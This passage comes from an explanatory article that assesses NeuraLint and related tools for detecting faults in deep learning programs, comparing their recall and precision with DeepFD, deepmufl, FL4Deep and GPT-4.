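| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.223 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.149 | 0.223 |

With three classes, the binary version depends on how the network divides the remaining 20% between the wrong answers. Both versions reach zero only when the network assigns 100% to the correct class, so the program would still train towards a sensible goal. A warning is reasonable, especially because the number of classes is not in the code.

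The decreasing filter sizes are 11, 5 and 3. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image recognition contest in 2012 by more than ten percentage points, uses 11, 5, 3, 3 and 3, so it would break Rule 21. It would also break Rule 2, which recommends starting all biases at zero, because its designers set many of them to 1 to avoid dead ReLUs. Designers of later networks mostly moved to small filters throughout, so AlexNet's success does not show that large early filters are a good choice today. But one of the two works that Nikanjam and colleagues cite for starting small and gradually increasing the size is the paper on VGG, whose filters are all 3 by 3, which supports keeping the size constant instead.

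AlexNet probably also explains the strange filter counts of 224, 55 and 13, which are the widths, in pixels, of its input and of two sets of its feature maps. The programmer seems to have copied the filter sizes correctly but entered these widths where Keras expects the number of filters. If so, Rule 20 found a real mistake, while Rule 21 warned about the filter sizes, which the programmer had copied correctly.

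None of this establishes why accuracy was low. Stack Overflow users suggested a smaller network and a different optimiser, but the programmer accepted none of the answers. Nikanjam and colleagues count the users' suggestion as a problem NeuraLint missed. They list all three violated rules for this program but count only two additional issues, and they don't explain the difference.

### A survey on the design rules

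Khomh's group also surveyed developers on whether they agreed with the design advice. *Design Smells in Deep Learning Programs* (Nikanjam and Khomh, 2021) describes eight "design smells", poor design choices that are likely to reduce accuracy. The smells correspond to all of NeuraLint's structure rules except Rule 18, which recommends that feature maps and dense layers get progressively smaller. The researchers emailed about 3,600 GitHub contributors, contacted 16 experts they knew and posted the survey on Reddit. They received 81 responses, 61 of them from people with at most three years' experience in deep learning.

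Agreement with the rules ranged from 47% to 68%. It was highest for Rule 17, which puts batch normalisation before dropout, and lowest for removing the bias before batch normalisation, which several respondents called redundant but harmless. Rule 21, on filter sizes, drew the most disagreement, with 49% agreeing and 27% disagreeing. One respondent had seen a large first filter followed by filters of constant size work better than gradually increasing sizes. Rule 20 had 63% agreement, but critics said the number of filters is a hyperparameter to tune for each task.

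Context matters for max-pooling too, which 56% supported and 26% opposed. Nikanjam and Khomh illustrate the smell with a program that uses average-pooling just before its output, where the network has one feature map per class and averaging each map produces that class's score. Max-pooling has worked better for a different task, shrinking feature maps between layers.

The survey measured opinions. Nikanjam and Khomh did not test whether the smells reduce accuracy, which would require training the same networks with and without them. Of the respondents, 90% thought a tool for detecting the smells would be useful, and 86% said they would use one.

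### What NeuraLint cannot check

NeuraLint's rules cover feedforward networks, in which data moves only from input to output, and particularly convolutional networks that classify images. Recurrent networks, which feed outputs back into the network, would need a meta-model that allows cycles. Some of the GitHub programs in the team's tests used convolutional layers for other purposes, such as extracting line drawings from pictures or classifying text. The meta-model can represent these programs, but Nikanjam and colleagues concluded that such programs need their own rules.

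The parser also limits NeuraLint. The team wrote it mainly for TensorFlow 1.15, and it can fail to recognise parts of programs written for other versions. It relies on finding the calls that build the network in the code, so a program that constructs its layers from a configuration file would need a custom parser. Supporting PyTorch would also require a new parser, though the meta-model could stay the same.

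Like any static tool, NeuraLint also lacks run-time information. One program in the tests crashed because the data it loaded had the wrong size. NeuraLint is meant to catch such failures before training, but it could not catch this one because the size was not in the code. For the same reason, the team wrote no rules for faults in the data or in the setup of graphics processors.

### DRLinter

The same method can work for other kinds of program with a new meta-model and new rules. In *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021), Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions in an environment, such as a game, and receiving rewards. Their tool, DRLinter, covers one algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action.

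The researchers examined 761 Stack Overflow posts and GitHub issues and found 27 relevant faults, which they sorted into 11 types. In one type, the programmer never makes the agent try random actions, so it settles on a mediocre strategy. In another, the program sets up the environment but never moves it to its next state. In DRLinter's rule for the second fault, the left-hand side is a program with an initialised environment, and the negative application condition is a "Step" node right after the initialisation. The transformation applies only if that node is absent, and it then marks the program as faulty.

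Nikanjam and colleagues tested DRLinter on 21 programs. It found the faults in all 15 programs that they had broken on purpose. On the six real programs, it had 75% recall and 100% precision. One fault it missed was an unsuitable activation function, which it couldn't detect because its meta-model leaves out the layers of the neural network. All six real programs were also among the examples the researchers had used to define the fault types and create the synthetic faults, so these figures are weak evidence of how DRLinter would do on unfamiliar code.

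## How well NeuraLint finds faults

Nikanjam and colleagues tested NeuraLint on 28 programs that they had broken on purpose and 34 programs with real faults. It found every inserted fault and 31 of the 44 known real ones, a recall of 70.5%. Other researchers later got much lower figures, largely because they used other kinds of fault and counted differently.

### The original test

To make the synthetic programs, Nikanjam and colleagues took working versions of two well-known image classifiers, LeNet and VGG-16, and wrote one or two faulty examples for each rule. NeuraLint found all 28, which mostly confirms that the rules work as intended.

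The real programs are a better test, but the team chose them to suit the tool. A Stack Overflow search for words related to NeuraLint's fault types produced 18 programs. The team also took 1,415 samples from earlier bug collections and removed those with fault types that NeuraLint does not cover, which left 566. It then discarded programs that depended on outdated library functions and code that did not build a network directly, which left 16.

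The 70.5% recall therefore applies to the kinds of fault that NeuraLint is designed to find. If it had the same recall on the estimated 51.7% of the 2020 catalogue that its rules cover, it would find about 36% of the whole catalogue.

| Source | Programs | Known faults | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, accepted answer | 20 | 26 | 20 | 76.9% |
| Stack Overflow, no accepted answer | 6 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
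| GitHub | 8 | 10 | 5 | 50% |

The GitHub programs were more complex, and NeuraLint missed some faults because they depended on run-time information. Other misses are harder to explain. For example, one program crashed, and the recommended fix was to change the size of its filters and pooling windows. Rule 7 seems to cover this fault, but NeuraLint reported only violations of Rules 5 and 10.

The count of 31 is also somewhat generous. In four programs, users recommended a single change to the last activation function, but the code broke both Rule 5 and Rule 10, so the team counted two known faults as found in each. Counting one fault per program instead gives 27 out of 40, or 67.5%. For another program, users suggested data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples), regularisation, smaller filters and a deeper network. The team credited NeuraLint with finding four known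 faults there, including an unnecessary bias before batch normalisation, which matches none of the suggestions. If only the filter size counts as a match in that program, recall falls further, to 60%.

NeuraLint also reported 33 problems that users and earlier studies had not mentioned, 29 of them design issues. Of the 14 in GitHub programs, 12 came from Rules 19 to 21, which cover pooling, filter counts and filter sizes. This advice had a mixed reception in the group's survey.

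The precision of 100% means only that the rule violations NeuraLint reported were real. Two of the authors independently checked the additional reports and agreed that the programs broke the rules. This check matters because a parser can misread code. But nobody retrained the networks with the recommended changes, so the test does not show whether the advice was useful. It also does not show how often NeuraLint would criticise a program that works well, because all 34 programs were faulty.

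### An outside comparison

Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, ran NeuraLint and three other tools on 22 faulty programs. Thirteen were mutants of programs that classify handwritten digits, small photos or news stories, with one fault each. The other nine were real programs from Stack Overflow, with 24 faults between them. The researchers took these nine from a collection of 58 used by the developers of DeepFD, one of the other tools, because they could not reliably reproduce the faults and fixes in the rest.

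The tools had to name the type of fault, such as a wrong loss function, and a tool's report counted as correct if the known fix changed the same thing. NeuraLint took about nine seconds per program. Its recall averaged 0.22 and its precision 0.23, but on the real programs alone they were 0.08 and 0.13.

Sorting the 37 faults by type explains much of the difference from the original test:

| Type of fault | Known faults | Found by NeuraLint |
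|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 6 | 0 |
| Number of epochs | 5 | 0 |
| Batch size | 4 | 0 |
| Choice of optimiser | 4 | 0 |
| Activation function | 9 | 2 |
| Loss function | 4 | 2 |
| Starting weights | 3 | 3 |
| Regularisation or data preparation | 2 | 0 |

The first four rows contain 19 of the 37 faults, and 15 of the 24 in real programs. NeuraLint's rules do not cover whether these settings are well chosen. For example, Rule 11 checks that a program has an optimiser and connects it properly, but not whether another optimiser would work better. Without these four rows and the last one, NeuraLint found 7 of 16 faults, or 44%. That is well below 70.5%, so scope does not fully explain the gap. The comparison also included no programs that crash, although NeuraLint was meant for such programs and they made up 16 of the 34 in the original test.

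A limitation of the parser had a smaller effect on recall. NeuraLint accepts an optimiser only as a text string such as `'sgd'`, which implies the library's default learning rate. Apparently for this reason, it could not analyse three programs whose only fault was the learning rate. The researchers scored these as failures, but leaving them out would raise average recall only to 0.25.

The precision of 0.23 and the original 100% measure different things. A program can break one of NeuraLint's rules while the known fix concerns a different setting, and the 0.23 counts such a report as wrong. The 0.23 is also an average that includes a zero for each of the ten programs on which NeuraLint reported nothing or could not run. NeuraLint made 16 reports on the other 12 programs, and 7 of these (44%) matched a known fault. Humbatova and colleagues also noticed a false alarm, which they left out of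 the scores, where NeuraLint advised using softmax in a program that already used it.

### Faults with more than one fix

In four of the programs, the known fault was a wrong activation function, but NeuraLint reported the loss function as the fault. A programmer can fix a mismatch between the two (Rule 10) by changing either one, so counting only the original fix as correct would mark a sensible diagnosis as wrong.

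Humbatova and colleagues therefore searched for alternative fixes, a method they call neutrality analysis:

1. Start with the faulty program and make every possible single change from a fixed list. The list includes replacing the loss or an activation function, multiplying or dividing the learning rate by ten, and deleting or duplicating a layer.
2. Train each changed program ten times and average the results on test data.
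3. Record the program as an alternative fix if it performs at least as well as the program with the known fix.
4. Take the five best of the programs that perform at least as well as the one they came from, and repeat the process with them.

The search ran for at most 48 hours and found alternative fixes for 18 of the 22 programs, with an average of 69 per mutant and 28 per real program. The researchers then compared each tool's reports with all the fixes and used the highest recall. NeuraLint's average recall rose to 0.39 and its precision to 0.40. On the 12 programs where it reported anything, precision averaged 0.74. Its reports were right much more often than the first comparison suggested, but this scoring is lenient because each alternative fix gives a tool another chance to match, and one digit classifier had 291 of them.

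DeepFD had the highest recall of the four tools, 0.31 with the original fixes and 0.61 with the alternatives. Its developers inserted faults into working programs, recorded how training went, and used the recordings to train classifiers that recognise faults in the activation function, loss, optimiser, learning rate and number of epochs. To diagnose a new program, DeepFD trains it 20 times, which took an average of 4.6 minutes in this comparison.

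DeepFD's precision rose from 0.19 to 0.41 according to the paper's summary, though the results for the individual programs average 0.37. DeepFD was therefore no more precise than NeuraLint, and the overall difference between the two tools was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). DeepFD also had an advantage on the real programs, because its developers chose its five fault types partly by looking at the collection these programs came from.

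### deepmufl and FL4Deep

A larger comparison supports the finding that NeuraLint misses many wrong activation functions. *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks* (Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) presented deepmufl, which looks for the faulty layer in a trained network. It makes small changes to each layer, such as halving the weights or replacing the activation function, and records which test examples get a different output. It treats a layer as suspicious if the changes mainly affect examples the network had got wrong.

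By default, deepmufl scores a change as the fraction of affected examples that the model originally got wrong. A layer's score is the highest score of any change to it. In one small classifier, the programmer had used ReLU on the last layer. Replacing it with softmax affected three wrongly classified examples and no correctly classified ones, so the change scored 1. Changes to the first layer affected only correctly classified examples and scored 0, so the tool ranked the last layer first.

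Ghanbari and colleagues tested NeuraLint and other fault-finding tools on 109 faulty Keras programs from Stack Overflow. NeuraLint detected 21 of the faults (19%), and three tools that monitor training detected 25 to 30. Deepmufl put a faulty layer at the top of its list for 53 programs (49%) with its best formula and for 26 to 47 with its other formulas.

The choice of programs favoured deepmufl, since Ghanbari and colleagues kept only those with faults it supports. Deepmufl needs a trained network, so the set included no programs that crash before training. Thirteen of the programs used recurrent networks, which NeuraLint's rules do not cover. Still, 80 of the 109 faults were wrong activation functions, and NeuraLint found 15 of them (19%), close to its 2 out of 9 in the outside comparison. NeuraLint's rules do not compare one non-linear activation function with another, so a sigmoid in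 a hidden layer satisfies them even if ReLU would work much better.

Khomh's group has since combined checks like NeuraLint's with monitoring in FL4Deep, a tool presented in *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024). FL4Deep collects facts about the code, the data, the installed software and the training run, then applies rules to infer likely faults. Several of the rules match NeuraLint's, including those on starting weights, redundant activation functions and the loss. The paper compares FL4Deep with other tools but not with NeuraLint, which all three authors had worked on.

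FL4Deep identified 24 of 26 activation faults and 11 of 16 loss faults in a set of 100 faulty programs. When Morovati and colleagues removed the information available before training, the tool found only 6 of the activation faults and 5 of the loss faults. When they instead removed the information from the training run, it found 22 activation faults and 8 loss faults. This is indirect evidence that reading the code can reveal many such faults, and that NeuraLint's low scores on them come from its particular rules and parser.

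### Language models

OpenAI's GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, did better than all four specialised tools on the 22 programs from the outside comparison. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) gave it each program and asked for a list of possible faults. The prompt usually named the dataset and the task, and mentioned bad design and poorly chosen settings as possible causes. GPT-4 took about 15 seconds per program.

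| Tool | Recall, original fixes | Precision, original fixes | Recall, with alternatives | Precision, with alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuraLint | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.46 |

GPT-4 gave an average of 6.5 suggestions per program, and longer lists tend to raise recall. Suppose a tool ignored the code and always advised checking the activation function, the loss, the learning rate and the number of epochs. Measured against the original fixes, it would have a recall of 0.65 and a precision of 0.27, better than either NeuraLint or DeepFD. Choosing those four takes some hindsight, but the example shows how easy the test is when a tool only has to name the type of fault. GPT-4 beat this checklist on both measures, so its suggestions must have depended at least partly on the programs themselves.

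GPT-4 may also have been trained on some of the answers, because the real programs come from public Stack Overflow posts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and say they partly addressed it by including mutants, which they are certain were not in the training data. GPT-4 named the fault in all 13 mutants, compared with a recall of 0.62 on the real programs, so memorizing the posts cannot be the main reason for its success. However, the mutants are altered versions of standard exercises, and the training data probably included working versions of those exercises.

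GPT-4's output was less convenient than NeuraLint's, because its answers varied between runs even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and only 58% of its suggestions could be matched to a type of fault. On the 12 programs where NeuraLint reported anything, GPT-4's precision with alternative fixes was 0.46, against NeuraLint's 0.74. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and language models have improved greatly since, so these results probably understate what a current model could do.

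Kim and colleagues also asked GPT-4 and two related models for better settings, then trained the networks with them. This tests whether the advice works, which the original NeuraLint study did not do. They measured the result as a share of the improvement from the known fix:

$$\frac{\text{new result} - \text{faulty result}}{\text{result with known fix} - \text{faulty result}}$$

One faulty news classifier had an accuracy of 28%, and the working version had 82%. GPT-4's settings raised the faulty version's accuracy to 81%, a gain of 53 out of a possible 54 percentage points, for a score of 0.98. Across 30 programs, GPT-4's median score was 1.0, so its settings typically worked as well as the known fix. Trying random settings for 20 times the original training time gave a median of 0.55.

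GPT-4 may not have needed to locate the faults to do this. In a preliminary test, telling the model which settings were faulty made little difference. GPT-4's settings also brought all seven faulty versions of the news classifier to the same 81%, which suggests that it mostly recommended settings known to work for the task. This approach fails when the fault is not in the settings. One of the real programs prepared its data incorrectly, which the models could not change. Its accuracy stayed at 10% with the settings from all three models, while the known fix raised it to 99%.
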